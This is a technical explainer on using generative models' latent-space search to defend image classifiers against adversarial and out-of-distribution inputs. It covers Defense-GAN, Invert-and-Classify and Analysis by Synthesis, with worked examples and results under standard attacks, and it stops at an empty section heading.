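# Searching a generative model's latent space to classify inputs or defend against suspicious ones

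## What latent-space inversion is and what counts as a suspicious input

An image generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Latent-space inversion goes the other way, searching for the code whose output is closest to a given picture. People usually use it to edit and restore photos. Since 2017, a smaller line of research has used the same search to protect image classifiers, the networks that label pictures, from inputs likely to fool them.

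Suppose someone has changed the grey levels in a scan of a handwritten 5 so slightly that a person still sees a 5, but the classifier now outputs 3. The defender also has a generator that was trained on ordinary handwritten digits and ideally produces only such digits.

The defender can clean the scan by searching the codes for the nearest generated digit and giving that digit to the classifier instead. This removes the faint changes if the generator cannot reproduce them. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) proposed this projection defence. The defender can also replace the ordinary classifier with ten generators, one for each digit, and search each one for its closest match to the scan. If the generator of 5s produces the closest match, the answer is 5. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced this classification by reconstruction.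 A third option is to give no label, and perhaps call a human, when even the nearest generated digit is far from the scan.

These methods all depend on the assumption that ordinary images are close to something the generator can produce and that suspicious ones are further away.

### Generators, codes and the prior

A generator G turns a code z into an image G(z), and its range is the set of all images it can produce. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, while the codes that Wang and colleagues used for digits had 10 or 15. The range is therefore a curved surface of at most 15 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, and almost every possible arrangement of pixels lies outside it.

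During training, the codes come from a fixed probability distribution called the prior, which is usually normal or uniform. Training therefore doesn't determine what G(z) should look like for codes far outside the prior.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator receives a mix of real training images and generated ones and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better separate real from generated images and updating the generator so that the discriminator gives its images a higher probability of being real. In theory, training ends when generated images have the same distribution as the data. GANs are hard to train in practice, and Samangouei and colleagues chose a variant, the Wasserstein GAN, for its stability.

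A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has two networks, but they work one after the other on the same image. The encoder maps a training image to a distribution over codes, and the decoder, which is the generator, maps a code from that distribution back to an image. Training balances two loss terms: the difference between the image and the decoder's copy of it, and the distance between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

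A VAE includes an encoder, which can give a first guess at an input's code in a single pass. A GAN has no encoder. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that a GAN's codes come from the prior, never from a training image, and that no part of its training produces a network that maps images to codes. The owner of a GAN therefore has to search for the code or train a third network to do the encoding. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (Creswell and Bharath, 2016) reports that such networks often gave poor reconstructions, in which a digit could lose its class as well as its style. That might be acceptable in photo editing, but a defence that turns a 5 into a 3 causes the kind of misclassification it is meant to prevent.

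### The search, with numbers

For an input x, the inversion problem is to

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² over z,

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of pixels. Call the best code z\*. Then G(z\*) is the reconstruction, and the distance that remains is the reconstruction error. Other measures of mismatch are possible: Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, a survey of the field, list perceptual and structural ones beside the pixel distance.

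Creswell and Bharath's procedure is typical. It draws a code at random from the prior, generates the code's image, and measures the mismatch with x. It then computes the gradient, which is how the mismatch would change if each number in the code went up slightly, and moves the code a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats these steps from the new code, and the generator's weights stay fixed throughout.

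A toy generator, G(z) = (z, z²), maps a single-number code to a two-pixel image, so its range is a parabola. No code produces the input x = (1, 0.5), because when the first pixel is 1, the second must be 1 too. The squared error between G(z) and x is (z − 1)² + (z² − 0.5)², and its gradient simplifies to 4z³ − 2. Gradient descent starts at z = 0 and subtracts 0.2 times the gradient at each step.

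| | z | G(z) | squared error | gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | (0, 0) | 1.250 | −2.000 |
| After one step | 0.400 | (0.400, 0.160) | 0.476 | −1.744 |
| After two steps | 0.749 | (0.749, 0.561) | 0.067 | −0.321 |

The gradient is zero at z = 0.794, where the output is (0.794, 0.630) and the squared error is 0.059. Two steps have covered most of the way there, but more steps cannot bring the error to zero because x is not in the range.

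These figures illustrate all three uses. A projection defence passes (0.794, 0.630) to the classifier instead of (1, 0.5). A rejection rule compares the squared error, 0.059, with a threshold. Classification by reconstruction needs a second class, such as one whose generator produces (z, 1 − z). The smallest squared error that generator can achieve for the same input is 0.125, which is larger than 0.059, so the input is assigned to the first class.

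The toy example has only one minimum, so every sensible search finds it. Real generators have many layers, and the search can stall in a local minimum, a code with lower error than nearby codes but not the lowest overall, as *Inverse mapping of face GANs* (2020) warns. Several codes may also produce the same image. This is a problem for anyone who wants the code itself, but the defences use only the image and its error.

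The objective doesn't keep the search inside the prior, either. Creswell and Bharath tried to keep it there by clipping each number in the code to the interval the prior draws from. On handwritten digits, the average pixel error was 0.027 without clipping and 0.032 with it. They saw this as an advantage, because the method needed no adjustment to the prior. For defense it may be a drawback, because a search that can reach unlikely codes has more ways to imitate an input it should fail to reproduce.

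Chen and colleagues report that in recent years researchers have focused less on searching for codes one at a time. The search is slow, and attention has moved to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps and whose starting noise serves as the code. Reconstruction error is still used as a warning sign, even without the search. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) uses it, together with a shift in the code, to flag tampered data inside a classifier, but gets the code from a VAE's encoder in one pass.

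*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes "model inversion" attacks, in which the attacker searches for a picture that a target classifier assigns strongly to a chosen class, in order to recover what the classifier's private training data looked like. This differs from latent-space inversion, despite the similar name, because the attacker has no picture to match.

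### Two kinds of suspicious input

The altered 5 is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, dates the discovery of an effective method for making such examples against neural networks to 2013. Its cases from outside the laboratory include stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs.

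An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data, but it need not be malicious. Wang and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier given a picture of an elephant. NIST's glossary defines the term more broadly to include data collected at a different time or under different conditions from the training data. An ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these", and its confidence is a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, then tested it on digits mixed with 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of the world's alphabets, after removing those that a person might read as digits. The classifier gave its highest possible confidence to 5,644 images, including 343 Omniglot characters, so no confidence threshold could have screened those characters out.

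The generator's error looked more promising. In the examples that Wang and colleagues display, the nearest generated digit was at a distance on the order of 0.001 from a real digit, and on the order of 0.01 from an Omniglot character that had fooled the classifier. However, a generator can also reproduce kinds of input that were absent from its training data. Creswell and Bharath trained one on 30 of Omniglot's writing systems, inverted characters from the other 20, and got sharp reconstructions, with one severe failure among those they show. They wanted this result as a step towards learning new characters from single examples, but it is a problem for a system meant to reject unfamiliar alphabets. It suggests that being "unlike the training data" is a matter of degree and depends on the generator.

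An out-of-distribution input can be any distance from the generator's range, but an adversarial example starts from a legitimate image and stays near it, so how far it can be from the range depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make.

### Measuring the attack and the attacker

Researchers measure that change, the perturbation, in two main ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and papers usually call its limit ε (epsilon). The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a 28 by 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 0.3 gives 0.3 under both norms. Changing every pixel by 0.3 still gives 0.3 under L-infinity, but 8.4 under L2.

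Altering an image can increase its distance from the generator's range by at most the L2 length of the change. A small perturbation therefore adds little to the reconstruction error, however good the search.

Samangouei and colleagues ran most of their tests at ε = 0.3, nearly a third of the full scale from black to white. They acknowledge that even people have trouble recognising some of their pictures of clothing after changes this large, so "slightly" in the definition describes these changes only loosely.

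Two attacks recur throughout this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in one step, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's loss on the true label. The perturbation is δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where x is the image, y its true label and J the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, reduces the total perturbation to the permitted size if it has exceeded it.

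Both need the classifier's gradient, and whether an attacker can compute it depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system. Vassilev and colleagues count adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence in place, as white-box. When the defence is a latent-code search, full knowledge includes the generator's weights and the number of search steps. Samangouei and colleagues even considered an attacker who knows the random codes from which each search will start.

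A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target classifier's internals and may only be able to submit images and see how they are classified, but the attack can still be effective. In the *Defense-GAN* experiments, the black-box attacker started with 150 digit images, added synthetic ones labelled by the target classifier, trained a substitute on the enlarged set and ran FGSM against the substitute. Images that fool one network often fool another, and the attack cut the undefended target's accuracy by up to 70 per cent.

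### The test sets

MNIST contains handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of each but shows clothing, which varies more within a class and is harder to generate and classify. Omniglot contains characters from 50 alphabets, with at least 14 characters in each, and its standard split puts different alphabets in the training and test sets. Scaled down to 28 by 28 pixels, its characters serve as unfamiliar inputs among the MNIST digits. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The early claims for latent-space search as a defence rest mostly on the small greyscale images. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no generative model that could reliably capture the variety of realistic photographs in a collection such as ImageNet.

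## The case for projecting an input onto the generator's range before classifying it

Samangouei and colleagues designed Defense-GAN as an extra step in front of an existing classifier. The defender first trains a GAN on the images that the classifier learned from, ignoring their labels. These are all clean images, so no adversarial example enters the training. When a new image x arrives, the defence works in four steps:

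1. Draw R starting codes at random.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared error ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Keep the final code with the smallest error, z\*.
4. Give G(z\*) to the classifier and use its answer as the label of x.

Most of the published tests used 200 gradient steps (L) for each of 10 random restarts (R), so one small greyscale image took 2,000 steps. The restarts give the search several chances to avoid a bad local minimum.

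The classifier can learn from the original training images or from the generator's reconstructions of them. In theory the choice shouldn't matter, because a good generator's reconstructions look almost the same as the originals. In the black-box tests, the two versions stayed within one percentage point of each other on MNIST but differed by up to eight points on Fashion-MNIST.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) independently developed nearly the same procedure, which they call Invert-and-Classify in *The Robust Manifold Defense*. The first version of their paper dates from December 2017, when Defense-GAN was still a conference submission. Their procedure also uses gradient descent, typically for more than 2,000 steps, to search for the code whose output is closest to the input. If this reconstruction is further from the input than a fixed distance η, the system rejects the input as unnatural.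 Otherwise, it classifies the reconstruction. They used a VAE decoder with 20-number codes for digits and a GAN with 128-number codes for faces. By 2019 they had found an attack that defeats the procedure and no longer recommended it, so the favourable evidence comes from the first version.

Two other defences clean the input without searching for a code. *MagNet* (2017) uses an autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained to copy ordinary images. It passes the input through the autoencoder once to move it closer to those images, and rejects inputs that the autoencoder copies badly. *PixelDefend* (2017) goes through the image pixel by pixel, replacing each value with the most likely one under a generative model, within a small range of the original.

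### Why projection should help

In theory, projection barely changes clean images. If both of the GAN's networks have enough capacity and training makes the distribution of generated images match that of the data, the average distance between a real image and the nearest generated one provably shrinks to zero. The classifier should then label a projected clean image as it did the original, so the defender can add projection to a classifier already in use without retraining it.

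The argument for altered images is weaker. Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesise that projection will reduce adversarial changes, reasoning that these changes follow a different distribution from the training images. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, call the assumption behind these defences the on-manifold conjecture. GAN training encourages the generator to produce images close to ordinary ones, but it does nothing to ensure that adversarial examples lie further from its output. An example is adversarial because the classifier gets it wrong, and the classifier plays no part in GAN training.

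Keeping the attack out of training means the defence doesn't depend on guessing the attack correctly. Adversarial training, the main alternative, adds adversarial examples to the classifier's training set, so the defender has to choose which attack to use and how strong to make it. In one of the black-box tests on MNIST, a classifier trained this way classified 96.5 per cent of images correctly when its training examples had the same ε as the attack, 0.3, but 62.2 per cent when they had half that ε. Projection doesn't require the defender to choose an attack or its strength, although its L and R still need tuning. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes Defense-GAN as compatible with any classifier and independent of how the attacker makes the examples.

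Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that a badly trained GAN would lower accuracy on clean and adversarial images alike.

### What projection removes in the linear case

We can calculate exactly what a projection removes when the generator is linear. Let G(z) = Az, where A is a matrix with a row for each of the n pixels and a column for each of the k numbers in the code z. The columns are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The range is then a flat k-dimensional surface, and the closest point on it to an input x is AAᵀx, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

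Suppose a clean image x lies in the range and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. Any δ is the sum of a part along the range, δ∥, and a part perpendicular to it, δ⊥. The projection gives

AAᵀ(x + δ) = x + δ∥.

The clean image comes back whole and the perpendicular part disappears, leaving the classifier to deal with δ∥ alone.

How much that helps depends on the direction of δ. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average its squared length is spread evenly over all n dimensions. Only k of those belong to the range. With 100 latent dimensions and 784 pixels, projection keeps 100/784, or about 13 per cent, of the noise's squared length, which is about 36 per cent of its length. An FGSM perturbation of length 8.4, the most that ε = 0.3 allows, would shrink to about 3.0 if it behaved like random noise.

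A similar result holds for real generators, which are curved. *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* (Heckel, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves that a gradient search over a deep generator's codes can reduce the squared length of Gaussian noise to a fraction on the order of k/n. This is probably the best theoretical support for using projection to clean images, but it covers random noise and may not hold for a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

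If the attacker picks δ = Av, where v is some change to the code, then AAᵀδ = δ and the projection removes none of the perturbation. Such a perturbation turns one image the generator can produce into another, perhaps by bending a stroke of a 3 towards an 8.

Projection restricts even this attacker. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. For small c, a perturbation of length c can raise an undefended classifier's loss by at most c‖g‖. After projection, the limit is c‖Aᵀg‖, which is never larger. If g pointed in a random direction, the attacker would need a perturbation about 2.8 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount.

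The direction of g is probably not random, because a digit classifier learns to respond to the differences between digits, and a digit generator has to reproduce those same differences. The more closely the classifier's sensitive directions match the generator's range, the less protection the projection gives.

### Accuracy under the original attacks

Samangouei and colleagues tested four small classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the black-box attack, they paired each classifier with two different substitute networks in turn and ran FGSM with ε = 0.3.

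They also ran three white-box attacks: FGSM, RAND+FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. RAND+FGSM shifts every pixel randomly by 0.05, then uses the remaining 0.25 for an FGSM step. Carlini-Wagner uses many optimisation steps to look for a small perturbation δ that changes the label. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f pushes the image x towards misclassification and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In all three attacks, the attacker also had the starting codes of each search.

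In a further white-box test, the classifiers labelled 64 by 64 pixel colour photographs from CelebA by gender. L was still 200, but R was only 2.

The table gives the lowest and highest percentage accuracy among the classifiers or combinations in each test. The Defense-GAN figures are for classifiers trained on reconstructions, and the adversarial training used FGSM examples with ε = 0.3.

| Test | No attack | Attack, no defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
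|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black-box FGSM | 96–100 | 21–81 | 88–94 | 46–76 | 11–98 |
| MNIST, white-box FGSM | 96–100 | 2–33 | 96–99 | 8–19 | 6–79 |
| MNIST, RAND+FGSM | 96–100 | 2–18 | 94–99 | 9–17 | 14–91 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 96–100 | 3–14 | 92–99 | 2–4 | 1–28 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box FGSM | 75–93 | 21–51 | 37–59 | 30–55 | 26–78 |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box FGSM | 75–93 | 8–14 | 63–90 | 9–17 | 14–80 |
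| Fashion-MNIST, RAND+FGSM | 75–93 | 9–13 | 66–89 | 10–16 | 12–70 |
| CelebA, white-box FGSM | 95–97 | 5–10 | 91–93 | 9–11 | 11–78 |
| CelebA, Carlini-Wagner | 95–97 | 4–7 | 75–82 | about 10 | 7–57 |

On MNIST, Defense-GAN kept every classifier's accuracy above 88 per cent under every attack, while the two rival defences were far less consistent. Adversarial training did better in half of the black-box combinations on MNIST and in six of the eight on Fashion-MNIST, but in its worst case it left the classifier less accurate than it was with no defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also describes Defense-GAN as the more stable defence in the black-box tests, although adversarial training is sometimes more robust.

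These tests used a weak form of adversarial training, with examples from a single-step attack. Its collapse under the Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore little evidence of how well training against a stronger attack could work.

The results on Fashion-MNIST are much less encouraging. Under the black-box attack, accuracy with Defense-GAN fell to between 37 and 59 per cent, which Samangouei and colleagues attribute to the size of the perturbation. A separate test on one classifier supports their explanation. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.3, accuracy on clothing fell from 88.4 to 51.3 per cent, while accuracy on digits fell only from 98.6 to 93.1 per cent. The defence did well on both datasets against the smaller perturbations.

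Defense-GAN's lowest accuracy on CelebA was 74.65 per cent, under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The same classifier scored 94.68 per cent without an attack and 5.75 per cent when attacked without a defence, so the projection recovered most of the lost accuracy. CelebA's faces are the most complex images in the paper, which has no results for CIFAR-10.

Invert-and-Classify gave similar results on faces, though against weaker attacks. Jalal and colleagues computed the adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and then gave them to the defended one, so the attacks did not account for the projection. FGSM with ε = 0.1 reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0 per cent, while the defended classifier scored 80 per cent. Three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack also reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0 per cent, while the defended classifier scored between 65 and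 77 per cent.

On clean faces, however, the projection lowered accuracy from 97 to 84 per cent. The theory predicts almost no loss for a perfect generator, so the 13-point drop shows how far this one was from perfect. Most of the accuracy lost under the milder attacks therefore came from the defence itself. With ε = 0.05, accuracy was 82 per cent, only two points below the 84 per cent on clean faces.

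The first version of the paper also tried to extend the idea to ImageNet, for which the group had no trained generator. It used a "deep image prior", where the search adjusts an untrained network until its output resembles the input. Such a network tends to copy the main structure of an image before the faint details, so the defender stops early, hoping to leave out the perturbation. On 1,000 images, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 71 to 2 per cent under an iterative attack with ε = 0.05, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. The defence raised that to 40 per cent but reduced accuracy on clean images to 52 per cent. The attack again targeted the classifier without the defence.

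### Why the search looked like a barrier to attackers

Both groups thought the search itself would protect the classifier, in addition to any cleaning it did. A white-box attacker wants to know how a small change to the input x would change the classifier's loss. The attacker can easily work back from the loss to the code z\*, because the classifier and the generator are ordinary networks, but getting from z\* back to x is harder because the search that produces z\* is a long computation.

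Write e(x, z) for the squared error and η for the step size. Each step of the search is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η ∇e(x, zₜ),

where the gradient is with respect to the code. The input x affects every step twice, once directly through e and once through zₜ, which already depends on x. To follow that influence, the attacker has to "unroll" the loop, treating the L steps as L layers of one very deep network, and apply the chain rule through all of them:

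dzₜ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₜ) dzₜ/dx − ηMₜ.

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₜ contains the second derivatives of e with respect to the code, and Mₜ contains its mixed derivatives with respect to the code and the input.

In the toy generator (z, z²), with the same input and step size as before, a tiny increase in the first pixel moves the code by 0.40 times that amount after one step, 0.65 times after two and 0.18 times after three. The ratio eventually settles at 0.26. In a generator with 100 latent dimensions and 784 pixels, this ratio becomes a matrix of 78,400 numbers, and the attacker has to track its influence through 200 steps.

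Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the computation becomes increasingly prohibitive as L, the number of search steps, grows. Jalal and colleagues tried unrolling their own search, which takes thousands of steps, and couldn't make the attack work. Chen, Xie and Zhu, who set out to break these defences, agree that plain unrolling is impractical even at 50 steps, and say the gradient is likely to vanish over that many steps.

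Samangouei and colleagues argue that a longer search protects better, citing an MNIST classifier that scored 98.8 per cent under white-box FGSM with 200 search steps and 94.7 per cent with 25. But a shorter search also gives worse reconstructions. With no attack, a different classifier's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 92.7 per cent when the steps were cut from 200 to 25, so poor reconstruction could explain the whole difference under attack.

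Jalal and colleagues also tried two ways to avoid attacking the search loop directly. They trained a substitute network to imitate the entire defended system, using training data that included adversarial examples for the inner classifier, and then attacked the substitute. They also trained an encoder to imitate only the search, which turned the system into an autoencoder similar to MagNet's. The autoencoder was easy to attack, but the resulting images usually failed to fool the system when it used the real search. This is the most direct evidence in either paper that a search is harder to attack than an encoder.

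This evidence still covers only the attacks that were tried, and Defense-GAN's own results give reason to doubt one of them. With the same ε, L and R, one Fashion-MNIST classifier scored 87.9 per cent under white-box FGSM but only 58.6 and 47.9 per cent under the two black-box versions. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack, so full knowledge should never make an attacker less successful. The white-box attack was probably not working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reaches the same conclusion from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which failed on most images even with no limit on the size of its perturbation. This suggests that unrolling the search had broken the gradients the attack relied on.

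## The case for choosing the class that reconstructs the input best

A projection defence still relies on an ordinary classifier to label the reconstruction. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, see this as a basic weakness because that classifier is as easy to fool as before. They propose removing it and taking the label from the generators.

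A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for the input, whereas an ordinary classifier learns what separates the classes from each other. Wang and colleagues point out that the idea is old. Deep belief networks, for example, modelled images together with their labels in 2006, but ordinary classifiers outperformed them over the following decade.

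### One search for each class

Wang and colleagues give each class c its own GAN or VAE, G_c, and choose the class whose search ends with the smallest distance ‖G_c(z) − x‖. They used ordinary pixel distance, although the rule works with any measure of similarity.

The rule resembles nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an input the label of the most similar training image. A generator can also produce images that lie between the training examples, so searching its latent space may find a closer match. Wang and colleagues show several digits that nearest-neighbour classification got wrong because the training set had no similar digit of the right class, while the VAE for that class could produce one. Search time also doesn't grow with the number of training images.

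Each decision comes with a reconstruction of the input from every class, so a person can see why the system chose its answer. If the system misclassifies a 6 as a 4, the reconstructions show whether the generator of 6s failed to match the input or the generator of 4s matched it too well.

These experiments tested unfamiliar inputs, not adversarial ones, so the 2017 paper introduced the rule without showing that it could resist an attacker. The best accuracy on ordinary digits, 98.35 per cent, came from VAEs that used the encoder's code directly, without a search.

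### How far an attacker has to go

Simple geometry gives the rule some protection. Suppose the input is at distance r from the closest image in its true class and at distance d from the closest image in any wrong class. An attacker then adds a perturbation δ of L2 length ε.

By the triangle inequality, moving the input by ε changes its distance to any fixed image by at most ε. The true class can therefore end up no further away than r + ε, and no wrong class can come closer than d − ε. The answer stays correct as long as

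r + ε < d − ε, or ε < (d − r)/2.

With d = 6 and r = 2, no perturbation shorter than 2 can change the answer, though one of exactly 2 could produce a tie, with both distances equal to 4. In the toy example with the parabola and the line, the squared errors of 0.059 and 0.125 correspond to distances of 0.244 and 0.354, so no perturbation shorter than about 0.055 can change the answer.

This is a worst case, in which the two closest images lie in exactly opposite directions from the input. If each class contained only one image and the two directions were at right angles, the attacker would need a length of 2.53 instead of 2.

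The guarantee holds for any generator, however curved its range, and needs no adversarial examples in training, but it assumes a perfect search. If the search misses the best code for a wrong class, it overestimates d and makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

The guarantee is also of little use against L-infinity attacks. On MNIST, a limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 8.4, so d would have to exceed r by 16.8 to rule out every such attack, when the L2 distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one is only 28.

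The same geometry suggests what a successful attack should look like. Let a be the closest image from the true class and b the closest from the wrong class. If these stay fixed, the perturbation changes the difference between the two squared errors by exactly

2δ · (b − a).

Only the part of δ that points from a towards b has any effect, so the attacker has to darken pixels that are darker in b than in a, and lighten those that are lighter. For example, to turn a 3 into an 8, the attacker has to start drawing the missing strokes.

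### Analysis by Synthesis: scoring each class by likelihood

Schott and colleagues call their version Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). It starts from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of class c given the image x is proportional to p(x | c) p(c). The likelihood, p(x | c), is how probable the image is within that class, and p(c) is how common the class is.

ABS trains one VAE per digit, with codes of eight numbers. Calculating the exact likelihood would mean averaging over every possible code, so ABS uses a lower bound on its logarithm, the same kind of bound that VAE training maximises. VAEs usually compute this bound with their encoder, but the encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool. ABS therefore uses the encoder only in training, and at test time runs a gradient search over codes, starting from the best of 8,000 random ones.

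The score for class c is

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ C − ‖G_c(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − K(z) ].

Here σ sets how much pixel noise the model expects, and C is a constant. K(z) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between a narrow normal distribution centred on z and the prior. For a standard normal prior it equals ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, which we can call K₀. The class with the highest score is therefore the one that achieves the lowest value of

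‖G_c(z) − x‖² + σ²‖z‖².

This is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on unlikely codes.

Schott and colleagues also tested Binary ABS, which uses the same trained networks but turns every pixel black or white before the search. It also multiplies each class's score by its own factor, between 0.96 and 1.06, to improve accuracy.

### The guarantee for Analysis by Synthesis

The penalty slightly changes the guarantee. Let z\* be the best code for the true class y on the clean image, and let r now be the distance from the image to G_y(z\*). After the attack, the search could still use z\*, so the true class's score is at least

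ℓ_y(x) − εr/σ² − ε²/(2σ²).

For the wrong class, assume the most favourable case, in which its closest image costs nothing extra in penalty. Its score is then at most

C − K₀ − (d − ε)²/(2σ²).

The guarantee ends where these two bounds meet. Setting them equal and multiplying by 2σ² makes the ε² terms cancel, leaving

ε = [d² + 2σ²(ℓ_y(x) + K₀ − C)] / [2(d + r)].

Substituting the definition of ℓ_y(x) gives

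ε = (d − r)/2 − σ²‖z\*‖² / [2(d + r)].

The first term is the triangle-inequality guarantee. The second is a deduction for the true class's code penalty, needed because the calculation includes that penalty but leaves out the wrong class's. With d = 6, r = 2, σ = 1 and ‖z\*‖² = 8, a typical value for an eight-number code drawn from the prior, the deduction is 0.5 and the guaranteed length falls from 2 to 1.5.

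The closed form printed in the 2018 preprint differs from the formula derived here. Its numerator is d + ℓ_y(x) − K₀, so d is not squared, the factor 2σ² is missing and K₀ has the opposite sign. With the same numbers, and C and K₀ both zero, it gives a limit of 0 instead of 1.5. The printed form is probably a misprint, because the preprint's two inequalities lead to the formula derived here, apart from an extra C in the first one. If Schott and colleagues used the printed form to calculate their published bounds, those bounds would need recalculating.

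They report an average guaranteed L2 length of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. An earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko achieved 0.48 with similar accuracy on clean digits. The L-infinity guarantee has no closed form, but a numerical search found a median of 0.06 for ABS, a fifth of the 0.3 that most MNIST tests allow.

### Results under three kinds of attack

Guarantees give a lower limit on the perturbation an attacker needs, and successful attacks give an upper limit. Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They measured its size in L2, L-infinity and L0 (the number of changed pixels).

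One of the attacks, Latent Descent, is designed specifically for ABS. It finds the most likely wrong class, moves the image 1 per cent of the way towards that class's reconstruction, and repeats until the label changes. It then shrinks the perturbation as far as possible. A new L0 attack adds black and white specks until the model misclassifies the image, then restores as many original pixels as it can without correcting the mistake.

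The main alternative was the network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It was trained on adversarial examples made with PGD, a stronger attack than the FGSM used for adversarial training in the Defense-GAN comparison. The network had kept more than 89 per cent accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks in the paper's own tests.

The table gives the median perturbation needed to fool each model, followed by its accuracy when the attacker must stay within a fixed limit.

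| Model | L2 median; accuracy at 1.5 | L-infinity median; accuracy at 0.3 | L0 median; accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1; 8% | 0.08; 0% | 9; 19% |
| Ordinary network, black-and-white input | 0.9; 3% | 0.34; 64% | 11; 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5; 53% | 0.19; 22% | 10; 34% |
| PGD-trained network | 1.4; 35% | 0.34; 88% | 4; 0% |
| ABS | 2.3; 80% | 0.23; 8% | 22; 78% |
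| Binary ABS | 1.3; 39% | 0.44; 77% | 36; 82% |

ABS did much better than the PGD-trained network under L2 and L0 but fell to 8 per cent under L-infinity, the only one of the three measures that the PGD network had trained against.

The formula for the attacker's effect, 2δ · (b − a), helps explain this pattern. With d = 6 and r = 2, the squared errors differ by 32. Changing one pixel by the full range from black to white can reduce that difference by at most 2, so an L0 attacker has to change at least 16 pixels. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, each pixel contributes less, but the attacker can change all of them. If the two reconstructions differ completely at 60 pixels, changing each of those by 0.3 can reduce the difference by 36, more than the 32 needed. This calculation is only a rough guide because it keeps the two reconstructions fixed, whereas the real search would adjust them.

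Most of Binary ABS's apparent robustness to L-infinity attacks may come from converting the input to black and white. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across the threshold of 0.5. The same step raised an ordinary network's accuracy under these attacks from 0 to 64 per cent without any generator. It also makes L2 attacks easier, because an attacker only needs to push a pixel just past the threshold to flip it completely. The median L2 perturbation was 1.3 for Binary ABS, against 2.3 for ABS.

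At the L-infinity limit of 0.3, the PGD-trained network was still more accurate than Binary ABS, at 88 per cent against 77 per cent. Schott and colleagues attribute this to the choice of limit, since the network was trained for perturbations of that size, and say that a limit of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS. The median perturbation needed to change a model's classification supports their explanation, at 0.34 for the PGD-trained network and 0.44 for Binary ABS.

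They also compared the smallest L2 adversarial examples by eye. For the ordinary networks, the changes were almost invisible. For the PGD-trained network, they were visible but seemed to have little to do with the shape of any digit. For the ABS models, the altered images often looked like something between the original digit and the one the model chose, so a person might also hesitate over them. This fits the geometry, and I think it is the best evidence that the generators changed what an attacker has to do. But it relies on the researchers' own reading of the images and covers only L2.

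ABS is guaranteed to withstand perturbations up to an average length of 0.690, while the best attacks needed a median length of 2.3, so a better attack might succeed somewhere in between. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that they had to estimate gradients numerically for ABS, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also describes ABS as stronger than adversarial training against L0 and L2 attacks, but difficult to extend to many classes. Extending it to colour photographs is even harder. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* scored 46 per cent under attack.

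### One generator for every class

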